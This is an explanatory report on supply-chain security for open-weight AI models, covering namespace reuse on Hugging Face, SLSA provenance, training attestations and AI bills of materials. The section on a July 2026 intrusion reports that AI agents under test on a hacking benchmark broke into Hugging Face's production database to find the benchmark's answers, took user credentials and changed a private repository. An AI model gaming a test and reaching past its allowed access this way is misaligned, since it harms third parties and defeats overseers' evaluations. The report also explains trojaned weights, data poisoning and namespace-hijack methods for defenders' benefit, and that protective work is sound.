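The risk is easiest to miss after a merger. Suppose a larger company buys the hospital's publisher, moves triage-8b to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for publisher/triage-8b to the model's new location, so the hospital's script keeps working and nobody edits it. A year later, an attacker registers the name "publisher" and uploads a different triage-8b. The redirect stops, and the next time the script runs, it downloads the attacker's version without an error. If the publisher had deleted the model without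 moving it, the script would have failed until the attacker uploaded a replacement, which might have made somebody look into it.

The researchers tried this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They searched Vertex AI's catalogue for models whose publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts, registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with code that connected back to their own machine. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the environment running it, which Google had confined to a container with limited reach. The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, and the researchers removed their code afterwards. They also found several reusable names on Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, and thousands of open-source projects that referred to such names.

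Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose publishers have disappeared, labels them "verification unsuccessful", and prevents users from deploying them on Vertex AI. The researchers also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but their article describes no fix by either company, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed. Google's scan protects people who deploy models through Vertex AI, but not a hospital that downloads them directly from Hugging Face.

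Under a rule like GitHub's, the attacker could not get the publisher's badge back without the publisher's domain. That would help someone who visited the page, but the hospital's script doesn't check for the badge. A signature check in the script would stop the attacker's files.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend a simpler precaution for people whose publishers don't sign. Hugging Face stores models in repositories that record every saved version and give each one an identifier computed from its contents. The hospital can put the identifier of the version it tested into its script, which is called pinning. If an attacker takes over the name and uploads other files, the script will fail because it can't find that version. The researchers also suggest scanning the model and keeping a copy on the hospital's own storage, and searching old code for model names that have become available. Pinning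 only guarantees that the hospital keeps getting the same files, including any trojan in the version it pinned.

### The July 2026 intrusion

A badge is also only as reliable as the hub's security, and Hugging Face had a serious breach in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but did not yet know whose it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been testing on a benchmark of hacking ability. The models had been looking for the benchmark's answers in Hugging Face's production database.

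Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. OpenAI's announcement does not mention any altered models, but it calls the incident a "platform-level compromise". In an August technical report, OpenAI added that its agents had obtained exposed user credentials with write access and had changed a private Hugging Face code repository, although nobody merged or released the change.

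The public models were probably not altered, but users have to rely on Hugging Face's own account of that. The intruders apparently wanted test answers, so they had little reason to poison anyone's model, and Hugging Face had good reason to search thoroughly for altered files. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a summary from deeplearning.ai, also reports no sign of altered public models, but it notes that the agents could have changed Hugging Face's private source code. Dubach describes a later finding by Hugging Face in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*: no unauthorised commit, container image or package had gone out through its software supply chain. He points out that this doesn't mean the intruders lacked the ability to write.

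Suppose the hospital had downloaded triage-8b on 12 July, while the intruders were inside. The badge on the publisher's page would have looked the same as the week before, because it shows who owns the account, not whether the hub's servers are secure. The hospital could have waited four days for Hugging Face's statement, which covers more than two million models in one sentence. If the publisher had signed the release before uploading it, the hospital could have checked the files on its own computer that afternoon. A valid signature would have shown that they matched what the publisher signed, whatever had happened at Hugging Face.

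That answer would be available only for models signed outside the hub. If a hub signed models for its publishers with a key on its own servers, an intruder who reached the key could sign altered files too. For an unsigned model, the publisher could compare its master copy with the files on the hub and announce the result, or post the hashes on its own website. A hospital that had recorded the hashes of an earlier download could make the comparison itself. But a volunteer who had quantized a model and kept no copy would have nothing to compare the files with, and neither would people downloading that model for the first time.

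## What does a provenance attestation prove about how a model was made?

A provenance attestation records where a file came from and which process made it. It covers the period before a model's release, when the kind of tampering that SolarWinds suffered can occur. Signatures and badges give users little information about that period. The most trustworthy attestations come from the system that ran the process, because the person who ordered the work could make false claims.

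### What the record contains

SLSA defines a standard format for these records, which uses the same in-toto statement as a model signature but with different contents. Suppose the hospital's publisher makes triage-8b by fine-tuning its own general-purpose model on a cloud service that produces SLSA provenance. The record might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | What it holds | Example for triage-8b |
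|---|---|---|
| subject | The output files and their hashes | model-00001-of-00004.safetensors, 41e8d7f2… |
| buildType | The kind of process, with rules for reading the other fields | Fine-tuning job, version 1 |
| externalParameters | Settings the customer chose | Script repository and branch, data folder, three passes over the data |
| internalParameters | Settings the platform chose | Type of machine |
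| resolvedDependencies | Files the process fetched, with hashes | Base weights, 9b30c1aa…; 40,000 training examples, e57f02d6… |
| builder.id | The platform that ran the job | The cloud service's web address |
| metadata | Run number, start and finish times | Run 212, 3 to 4 March |
| byproducts | Other files that could help an investigation | Training log |

How much checking a field needs depends on who controls it. SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted, because anyone with access to the publisher's account could have set them. The hospital has to compare them with the values it expects and should reject any it doesn't recognise. It doesn't need to check the internal parameters, because the platform set them and the hospital already trusts the platform.

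When the hospital trusts a builder, it trusts all the software, hardware and people involved to run the job faithfully and record it correctly. The hospital must also accept only particular pairs of signer and builder. For example, a record that names Google's build service is worthless unless Google signed it.

The list of dependencies is less reliable than the rest of the attestation. SLSA requires only a "best effort" at completeness, even at its highest current level. If a training script downloads a second script, which then downloads an archive, the list should include both, but the platform may miss them.

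A provenance attestation can be accurate without showing whether the build trained the model, which could be the most important thing to know. A training script could download finished weights from another site and save them as its own output, and the record would still give the correct hash and builder. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, doesn't count this as forgery, because any build can produce a file by copying it from input to output. A hospital that wanted to know whether training took place would have to read the script.

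The record is also of little use to a hospital that doesn't know what the record should contain. Suppose a thief logs in to the publisher's cloud account and starts the official fine-tuning job with a different data folder. The platform records that folder and signs the record as usual. The hospital will reject the model only if the publisher has told it which folder to expect.

### What each build level adds

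The current version of SLSA, 1.2, has a Build track that grades the process that turns source into a finished file, from L0, which has no requirements, to L3. It grades the handling of source code separately, on a Source track. An earlier version used a single scale from 1 to 4 that covered both, so an old claim of "SLSA 4" doesn't match any current build level.

Build L1 requires a record, but the record may be incomplete and unsigned. If the publisher trained triage-8b on its own server and a program there wrote the record, that could be enough to meet L1. L1 helps catch honest mistakes, such as releasing weights trained with the wrong version of a script, but anyone can forge the record.

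At L2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record. Someone who altered the weights after training would have to forge the platform's signature or get the platform to run a dishonest job. According to SLSA, this should deter unsophisticated attackers and employees who could lose their jobs, but an attack "may be easy to perform".

L3 adds protection during the build. The platform must prevent one run from influencing another, even within the same project, and must keep its signing secrets out of reach of customer-defined steps. The record must also include every way an outsider could have influenced the run. Forging the record should then require exploiting a platform flaw that is beyond most attackers' abilities. Most existing platforms would need significant changes to reach this level.

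In a 2026 article, SLSA explains that L2 and L3 differ in whom users trust. At L2, users trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, because the customer controls the environment where the build runs. At L3, they trust the platform instead. Developers can reach L3 on GitHub by calling a shared workflow that they can't edit from their own project, but they then have to trust whoever controls it.

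The working draft proposes an L4, not included in version 1.2, at which the platform would guarantee a complete list of dependencies. The platform could do this, for example, by fetching them all itself before the build or by intercepting the build's network traffic. If a script secretly downloaded finished weights, the download would then appear in the record.

### Where attacks enter

The draft labels SLSA's nine entry points for attacks A to I. The model examples in this table are illustrations.

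| Entry point | Example with a model | SLSA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | The publisher plants a trojan | No direct protection |
| B. Changes to the source | An employee adds a malicious line to the training script | Source track, up to review by two people |
| C. Source hosting | Staff at the hosting site alter the script | Partial: users should rely on the site's claims only if they trust its internal controls |
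| D. Build parameters | A thief runs the official job on another dataset | Compare the record with expected values |
| E. Build process | Another job on the same machine swaps the training files | Build L2 and L3 |
| F. Publication | Someone uploads weights that the official job never produced | Require a record with a matching hash and, from L2, a valid signature |
| G. Distribution | An intruder at the hub replaces the files | The same check, made by the user |
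| H. Selection | The user picks a lookalike account | None for lookalike names |
| I. Use | The hospital lets the model turn patients away unsupervised | None |

Row H means the people behind the fake Privacy Filter page could have obtained a genuine provenance attestation for their own repository. It would have correctly shown that the files came from Open-OSS.

Every dependency has its own set of these threats. Triage-8b depends on the publisher's general-purpose model and on the software that trained both models. A careful verifier would therefore look for a record of each input, then of that input's own inputs, and so on. The draft acknowledges that most open-source projects don't yet publish the attestations this would require.

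### What is the source of a model?

SLSA works best for ordinary programs. A reviewer can read the source to look for malicious code, and a second party can repeat the build that turns the source into a package, often within minutes.

A model's closest equivalent to source code is the combination of its training code, data, base weights and settings. A person can read the code and could read the fine-tuning examples, although 40,000 of them at thirty seconds each would take about eight working weeks. Nobody can read all the text used to train a large general-purpose model. The base weights are themselves the output of an earlier build.

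SLSA's draft discusses a similar problem with images. When an attacker proposes a change to a picture file, the reviewer sees only a list of altered bytes. The draft's solution is to have the review system display the picture. There is no comparable way to display eight billion weights so that a reviewer would notice a trojan.

The provenance record lists the hashes of the data and base weights. If the publisher's dataset is public, the hospital can download it and confirm that it has the same files. If the dataset is private, the hash still lets an auditor detect whether the publisher has substituted a cleaned-up dataset for the original, because the hashes would not match.

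The word "build" fits some kinds of training better than others. A fine-tuning job may finish in a few hours without anyone touching it. Training a large general-purpose model can take weeks on thousands of chips, and engineers may restart it after failures or change settings partway through. The draft considers a platform that lets a project's owners log in to a running build. At L3, the record would have to include that access, and a verifier who did not expect it would reject the result. A strict L3 process would therefore forbid much of what engineers do to keep a long training run going. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) observed in *Atlas* that SLSA was beginning to see some use for fine-tuning.

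Repeating a training run also may not produce bit-for-bit identical weights. Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 1 when calculated from left to right. But if the computer first adds 1 to −100,000,000, it rounds the result back to −100,000,000, because the format can't represent −99,999,999. Adding 100,000,000 then gives 0. Graphics cards add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs and between types of card. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so tiny differences can grow. Programmers can sometimes force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

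Independent parties, which SLSA calls rebuilders, can check a software package by building it from the same source on their own machines. If the build is reproducible, a clean rebuild will expose a poisoned original because the two files will differ. With a model, two honest training runs can produce different files, so a mismatch doesn't show that the original was poisoned. Rebuilders could test whether the two models behave similarly, but they would probably miss a trojan.

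### Recording a training run

Researchers have built several systems that record training more closely than an ordinary build platform does. They differ mainly in whether users have to trust the system's operator or the maker of its chips.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype training service that produces the attestation itself, rather than leaving it to the developer. A developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and the training settings, and the service trains the model in an isolated container. It then hashes the inputs, the trained model, the logs and the test scores, puts the hashes in a signed attestation, and generates a signed AI bill of materials that refers to it. A verifier can send the service any of these files to check whether it matches the recorded hash.

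The service needs no special hardware, and the researchers tested it on a machine with a consumer graphics card. Generating the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. These jobs were small, and hashing time grows with file size. Recording a 16-gigabyte model would therefore take longer, but still only a tiny fraction of its training time.

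Developers can't run their own code in the service, because that code might falsify the record. The prototype supports only classification and regression on tables and images, and only in TensorFlow, so the publisher could not use it to make triage-8b. Vandendriessche and colleagues also identify a way to smuggle code in: a model file in the Keras format can contain a layer that runs arbitrary code when the service loads the model. The service loads such files in a safe mode inside the container, but the researchers acknowledge that an attacker might get around this. They also state that the service would not detect a dataset in the correct format but with poisoned contents.

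Someone has to run the service honestly and protect its signing key. The researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it. A hospital might reasonably trust an agency more than an unknown publisher. It is less clear whether publishers would hand over their training data.

The alternative is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor where a program can run without interference from the machine's owner or operating system. The processor can also produce a report that includes a hash of the program, signed with a key that the chip maker vouches for. A verifier who knows what the program does can then conclude that it ran as written, even on a computer owned by someone they distrust.

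*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) attests training that runs inside a protected area created by Intel's SGX technology. The system loads the dataset, a description of the network's structure and the training settings into this area, trains the model there, and hashes the inputs and the trained model. The processor then signs a statement that links the hashes. A publisher could therefore prove that a particular model was trained on a dataset with a particular hash, without showing anyone the dataset. The system can also attest a property of the data, such as the ratio of men to women, or a model's accuracy on a particular test set.

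Duddu and colleagues measured an overhead of at most 0.32% for proof of training, and 0.01% or less for their larger models. These percentages compare Laminator with the same training already running in the protected area on an ordinary processor, with no graphics card. The largest model had 14.7 million weights and took almost eleven hours to train. The hospital's model has more than 500 times as many weights. Although the recording adds little overhead, training a modern language model this way would be extremely slow. Duddu and colleagues plan to support NVIDIA's H100, a graphics card with its own trusted execution environment, which could remove most of this difficulty.

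Atlas, from researchers at Intel, extends the idea to a series of steps. At each step, such as data preparation, fine-tuning or evaluation, a program hashes all inputs and outputs. Intel's TDX, which protects an entire virtual machine, supplies evidence about the software running there. At the end of the step, the program signs a record with a key generated in the protected environment. Each record also includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to the original data. The records go into an extended version of Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

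The verifier also needs known-good hashes for the approved files and software. Atlas keeps these in the log, so users have to trust whoever runs the log and maintains the hashes, as well as the chip maker. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer, but they describe these tests as preliminary. They also list graphics cards as a weak point, because support for attesting what happens on them was still limited.

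The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has worked on a related architecture called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). It provides a common way to register signed claims about a product in a log that others can audit. Spoczynski and colleagues describe SCITT as using trusted hardware to help control who may submit claims. An entry would show that a publisher made a claim about a training run and would prevent the publisher from quietly withdrawing it, but the log's operator would not have observed the training.

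AICert takes a simpler approach, according to Vandendriessche and colleagues. Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, built it around the trusted platform module, a security component in many computers that records hashes of the software as the machine starts. AICert links those hashes to the training settings, the dataset hashes and the finished weights. It supports fine-tuning inside a prepared software container based on Axolotl, a popular fine-tuning program. This gives good evidence of which software the machine started with, but much less detail about what happened during the training run. Vandendriessche and colleagues give no figure for AICert's cost.

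Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted hardware such as SGX and TDX by observing side effects such as timing. Atlas excludes these attacks from its scope. Duddu and colleagues leave them to the chip makers, but acknowledge that a leaked signing key would undermine the attestations. Someone with such a key could sign a record of training that never happened. Vandendriessche and colleagues see this history, along with the cost and the dependence on one manufacturer, as reasons to avoid special hardware at first. However, anyone who stole the single signing key of their own service could also forge records.

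### Proving that weights came from given data

A zero-knowledge proof of training could in principle remove the need to trust either the operator or the chip. The publisher releases hashes of the dataset and the weights, along with a proof that running the training program on that dataset produces those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data.

The difficulty is that producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Duddu and colleagues cite a result for logistic regression, a simple statistical model with roughly one weight per input. A single pass through 262,144 records of 1,024 attributes each took 72 seconds, including the proof. The hospital's model has about eight million times as many weights, and its arithmetic is harder to express in a form that these proofs support. In 2024, Duddu and colleagues considered extending the method to neural networks an open problem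 because of the overhead.

Secure multiparty computation lets a publisher and a verifier train a model together without revealing their data to each other. But the publisher has to train the model again with each new verifier, which would be impractical for a model with thousands of users.

Another method, proof-of-learning, avoids heavy cryptography. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier repeats a few of the intervals and checks that the results are close to the saved weights. The check can't require an exact match because training may not repeat exactly, and a dishonest trainer can exploit this tolerance. Duddu and colleagues dismiss the method because other researchers have shown that it is easy to evade.

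Even a perfect proof that took little compute would show only that these weights came from this data by this procedure, and it would still be valid if the dataset were poisoned. Duddu and colleagues likewise say that their own attestations guarantee that a computation took place but not that it was correct.

### TanStack and Ultralytics

Attackers have already obtained valid provenance attestations for malicious files. The two best-known cases involve software packages, not models, but a training pipeline could have the same weakness that the attackers exploited.

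TanStack is a collection of JavaScript libraries for web applications that developers install from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. Their worm also spread to other projects, affecting more than 170 packages, including some under the names of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

According to SLSA's article about the attack, TanStack had a GitHub workflow that ran code from outsiders' pull requests (proposed changes) with the main repository's privileges. The attackers submitted a pull request whose code placed poisoned files in a cache of downloaded packages that other workflows also used. When the official release workflow next ran, it loaded the poisoned files. The attackers' code then found the token that proved the workflow's identity in the running job's memory, and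 used it to publish the packages and sign their provenance through Sigstore.

The malicious packages' provenance accurately listed TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's own machines. A user who compared each of those fields with the expected values would have accepted the packages.

Several reports said the packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build L3. The attestations were valid, but the reports got the level wrong. According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only L2. SLSA has an interest in defending its highest level, but its published requirements support its account. L3 requires that one run can't influence another and that a build can't reach the secrets used for signing. The attackers used one run to influence another and reached the signing secrets from a build.

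SLSA argues convincingly that a platform that met L3 would have stopped the poisoned cache and therefore this attack. But the mistake that let outsiders run code is outside SLSA's scope, and SLSA notes that attackers also use it to steal publishing credentials. An attacker with one of those would not need the cache. L3 also doesn't show that the source code or the build instructions are harmless, only that the platform followed them faithfully.

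Other kinds of evidence could have exposed the attack sooner. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed, because a test caught a problem after the stolen token had been used to publish them. SLSA's standard tools don't check whether a run succeeded, but an alert for packages published by failed runs would have gone off within minutes. SLSA recommends independent rebuilders, whose machines would not have shared the poisoned cache. It also proposes that a trusted verifier check the evidence and publish one signed summary for users who can't examine it all themselves.

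Attackers had published malicious packages with valid provenance before the TanStack attack, which some security vendors called the first such case. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package that many programmers use for image-recognition models, also through a GitHub workflow and a poisoned cache. They published the first malicious releases through the project's own workflow, so those releases had valid attestations on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Later releases had no attestations because the attackers uploaded them directly with a stolen upload token.

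The broad claim that TanStack was the first is therefore wrong, because the Ultralytics case came about seventeen months earlier. TanStack may still have been the first case of malicious npm packages with valid SLSA provenance. The Ultralytics packages were on a different registry, and their attestations identified the workflow that published each file, which is less information than a full SLSA record contains.

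The attestations helped the people investigating the Ultralytics attack. The early releases had attestations that traced them to the project's own workflow. The later ones had none, which indicated that the attackers had switched to a stolen credential. Maintainers could then look for both the vulnerable workflow and the leaked token. A user who refused any release without an attestation would have avoided the later releases, but not the first ones.

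A comparable attack on a model might target its training data. Preparing text for training takes time, so engineers often save the processed version and reuse it in later jobs. Suppose the publisher's cloud service lets several jobs share that storage, and someone who can run an unimportant experiment replaces the processed examples for triage-8b. The official fine-tuning job then trains on the poisoned examples, even though its provenance lists the correct script, dataset and platform. An L3 platform would keep the experiment from changing files that the official job uses.

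### A publisher who intends harm

The attacker may be the publisher itself, rather than an outsider or a dishonest employee. Its scripts, data and build instructions can then all be malicious from the start, and an uncompromised build platform will record them accurately. SLSA's draft states that its controls can't directly prevent this, and calls the decision to trust a producer "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

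The draft gives users two grounds for that judgement. The first is that the project is open source and has many active users, who may notice bad code. This is weaker for an open-weight model than for a program, because thousands of people may run triage-8b every day without any of them typing the trigger. The second is that the organisation would suffer legally or commercially if it harmed its users. That also applies to models, and it is a good reason for a hospital to prefer a well-known company it has a contract with.

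SLSA doesn't protect against some dishonest insiders either. Its Source track can require a second person to approve every change, but the draft lists three ways around this that it doesn't address: two colleagues can collude, an author can write a malicious change that looks harmless, or a reviewer can approve a change without reading it. The third is easy to imagine when a change adds several thousand training examples.

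Systems that use trusted hardware, such as Duddu and colleagues' Laminator, can prevent a publisher from lying about which dataset it used, even if the publisher controls the whole computer except for the protected area. But the publisher still chooses the dataset, so it could plant a trojan by training on poisoned examples inside the protected area and receive a genuine attestation that includes their hash. If someone later discovered the trojan and obtained a copy of the poisoned data, the hash would be strong evidence that the publisher had trained on it.

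## What does an AI bill of materials tell its reader, and how much of it is filled in?

A provenance attestation covers one run of one process, but the hospital also needs to know what its whole triage system consists of. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) covers the model, the data behind it, the program that runs it and the licences on all of these. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in an ordinary program. Security teams use SBOMs to manage vulnerabilities, assess risks and respond to incidents, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026), a notice for water utilities.

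### An entry for the hospital's model

Suppose the volunteer who made the 4-bit copy of triage-8b publishes an AIBOM with it. In CycloneDX, one of the two main formats, the model's entry might look like this, with invented values and a shortened hash:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "publisher": "volunteer",
  "name": "triage-8b-4bit",
  "version": "1.0",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b83e5c19…"}],
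  "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "publisher": "publisher",
      "name": "triage-8b",
      "version": "March"
    }]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "text-generation",
      "datasets": [{"ref": "triage-examples"}]
    },
    "considerations": {
      "technicalLimitations": ["Tested on English notes only"]
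    }
  }
}
```

The hash ties the entry to one GGUF file, and the pedigree names the model the volunteer started from. In a similar CycloneDX example for a text-to-speech model, the ancestor's entry links to the base model's own bill of materials. A program could follow such links from the 4-bit copy to triage-8b and on to the publisher's general-purpose model. A separate entry gives the dataset's location and whether it is public. Other entries would cover the program that runs the model and the libraries it uses.

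The volunteer who wrote the entry computed the hash and can be sure of it, but could only copy the dataset's name from the publisher's page and has no way to check it. Someone reading the entry can't tell which values the volunteer checked.

### CycloneDX and SPDX

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The standards body Ecma International adopted version 1.7 in December 2025. Its *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) covers machine learning models, along with software, hardware, services and vulnerabilities.

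The other main format is SPDX (System Package Data Exchange), a Linux Foundation project that began as a way to record software licences. Since version 3.0 it has had a profile for AI models and another for datasets. According to the SPDX AI Working Group, the AI profile covers a model's architecture, training, test results and dependencies. The group says the dataset profile covers where the data came from, how it was collected and processed, and any restrictions on its use. ISO's *SPDX Specification V3.0* was still a draft international standard in June 2026.

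A CycloneDX file is mainly a list of components with details nested inside each one. SPDX stores a graph, in which models, datasets, people and licences are separate items and each connection between them is recorded separately. The SPDX 3.1 release candidate has 76 types of relationship, up from 59, and new profiles for hardware, services and safety (Bennet, 2026, *What's new in SPDX 3.1*). A graph suits a car maker that wants to trace a chip through five suppliers. The hospital could use either format, and some tools export the same record in both.

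Neither format requires much information. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires only the format's name and version at the top level of a file. The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile require each model's entry to state both the licence its producer declares and the one the list's author concludes is correct. A file can therefore follow either set of rules without naming the training data or the base model.

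### The G7's minimum elements

In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries and the European Union published a list of what an SBOM for AI should contain. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's announcement, is dated 13 May. The document groups 50 elements into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Example for the hospital |
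|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself | Who wrote it, with which tool, and when |
| System-level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole | Notes go in, summaries come out, nothing leaves the building |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, lineage, training and licence | The 4-bit copy and its ancestors |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's origin, hash, sensitivity and licence | The 40,000 training examples |
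| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, and a link to a hardware list | Graphics card driver |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, security contacts and links to known vulnerabilities | Who may log in to the triage computer |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures | Uptime during night shifts |

These elements are voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that they create no requirements, standards or legislation, though some countries may require some of the same information by law. The law firm Morgan Lewis says in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that the parallel obligations in the EU's AI Act will be binding once they take effect. The AI elements supplement the ordinary elements for software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for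 a software bill of materials* (2026) lists those ordinary elements, which replace an American list from 2021 and apply to all software, including AI software.

Some of the metadata elements help a reader judge the rest of the list. The list's author and the model's producer have separate fields, so a hospital can see when someone other than the producer wrote the list. The "generation context" field gives the stage at which the author made the list, such as before, during or after the build. An author who can't access a model's file should enter its hash as unknown rather than leave it blank, because a blank could also mean that the author forgot.

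### What 97,940 generated records contain

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of an AIBOM can be filled in from public Hugging Face pages. They started from a snapshot of 2.94 million models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each one, which reads the model's page, metadata and configuration and writes a CycloneDX file. They left any gaps unfilled so they could measure them.

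The generator also scores each record out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and awards each category's points in proportion to the number of fields filled. In this table, the last column multiplies the study's averages by the points available:

| Category | Points available | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
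| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

These add up to about 57. The generator then deducts 10% if two or three fields it classes as critical are missing, or 20% if four or more are, and a further 5% if at least five "important" fields are missing. The mean final score was 54.3.

The generator itself fills in the four required fields (the format's name and version, and the file's serial number and version), so the perfect result for them is not evidence about publishers. In the metadata category, it filled the same two fields out of five for nearly every model. The lowest score in the study was 46.6, which is what a record gets with the lowest result in every category and a 5% deduction. The highest was 68.7, and the average was only about a third of the way up that range.

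About 73% of the records included a licence and 39% named a dataset. Hyperparameters (training settings) appeared in 25%, technical limitations in 17% and a safety risk assessment in 10%. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text, so a hospital that checked only whether the field was filled would have accepted the placeholders too.

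Seven model-card fields were empty in every record, including intended use, ethical considerations and information about training. Describing intended use is one of the main purposes of a model card, so it seems unlikely that every publisher left it out. The generator probably failed to find the text or put it in the right field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may have affected which fields appear. The results therefore reflect both what publishers wrote and how well the tool extracted it, and someone reading the model pages by hand might fill in considerably more.

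*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes an earlier trial of automatic collection at a large software company in 2024. Web scraping and outside data services filled only 40% of the fields for models made by others.

When a model's page linked to a research paper and named a dataset, 49% of the records listed technical limitations, compared with 7% when it did neither. Of the 82,591 text-generation models in the study, the kind the hospital wants, 59% had pages that did neither. Having more than 100 downloads doesn't guarantee good documentation, and the less popular models left out of the study may be documented even less well.

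A large share of the 269 models with the top score were GGUF files, so the volunteer's 4-bit copy could score as well as any model on the site. A volunteer can take the licence, paper and dataset details from the original's page, and the copy would get the same points for them even if its weights were unrelated to the original.

The score counts filled fields without checking whether their contents are true. A publisher would gain as many points for naming a false dataset as for naming the real one, and removing an honest list of limitations would lower a model's score. The study's fields also omit the base model, which the hospital would need to trace a problem back to its source. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's field for the base model is optional and unverified, and that over 60% of models on the site have no documented parent.

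### Declared, signed and recorded lists

Apart from the details the generator supplied itself, those 97,940 records are declared AIBOMs, meaning they repeat what somebody wrote on a model's page. Commercial tools can work similarly. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a product that collects whatever metadata the model's source offers and lets users with permission edit some of the fields. Users can export the result as CycloneDX or SPDX for an audit, so an auditor could receive a file in a standard format whose contents came from an anonymous uploader.

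The G7 elements include the author's digital signature, which shows who wrote the list but doesn't make its contents true. If the volunteer started from a doctored model but entered triage-8b as the ancestor, the signature would still be valid. The hospital could use the signature in a dispute, because the volunteer could not easily deny having made the false statement.

It also matters who signs the bill of materials. If the hospital's IT staff ran OWASP's generator and signed the output, they would be signing claims that the volunteer made.

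A bill of materials written by the system that trained the model, such as AIBoMGen's training service, is better evidence, but it would also list a poisoned dataset without any warning.

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model's bill of materials could be more detailed. Its publisher could declare the base checkpoints, merges and major datasets, as well as the models that generated synthetic training data or graded the model's answers during training. The publisher may be the only party who knows some of these, and an omission would be hard for anyone else to notice.

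### Matching parts against known vulnerabilities

An ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM) is useful mainly because people publish lists of known flaws to check it against. In December 2021, a severe flaw came to light in Log4j, a Java library for writing log files that a great many programs contained. Companies had to find every program that used it, and often didn't know which ones did. With an SBOM for each program, a scanner can find them by comparing the library's identifier, such as `pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1`, with the affected versions listed under the same name in a vulnerability database.

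The hospital can do this immediately for the software in its AI system. The program that runs the model, its Python libraries and the graphics card driver are all ordinary software of the kind that existing databases cover. For this reason, the G7 group says that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself and must be connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

Models can have the same kind of identifier, and every record in the study by Erfan and colleagues had one. A scanner could therefore look up the hospital's model by name if a database of trojaned models existed. A link to such a database would go in the G7's "vulnerability referencing" element, but the G7 document doesn't name a shared one. Its example is a link to the provider's own security page. An honest publisher might use that page to report a trojan planted by an intruder, but a publisher that planted the trojan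 itself wouldn't report it.

The security database that Nguyen and colleagues used to study flagged models lists individual models on Hugging Face, but its "backdoor" category doesn't cover trojans in the learned weights.

A register of trojaned models would also be harder to keep than a list of software flaws. A flaw in Log4j affects a numbered range of versions, but a trojan can pass into models that other people have fine-tuned and renamed, each with its own hash. An entry would need to identify those models too. Its author would also have to decide whether to publish the trigger, which would let other people confirm the finding but would also let anyone set off the trojan in every copy still in use.

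### Finding the systems that use a bad model

An AIBOM becomes most useful for trojans after somebody has found one. In June, let us say, the publisher announces that an intruder altered its general-purpose model, general-8b, before the company built triage-8b from it. The hospital has an AIBOM for each of its AI systems and searches them:

| System | Model in use | Declared ancestors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
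| Emergency triage | triage-8b-4bit | triage-8b, general-8b | Affected |
| Discharge letters | letters-8b, fine-tuned by the hospital | general-8b | Affected |
| Dictation | An unrelated speech model | Another company's speech model | No declared link |
| Billing codes | coder-7b | None given | Unknown |

A search for the hash of general-8b would have found none of these systems, because fine-tuning and quantization produce new files with different hashes. Searching the lists works only because they name the ancestor models. The billing system shows the problem with an incomplete list, and if most models on Hugging Face document no parent, unknowns like this will be common.

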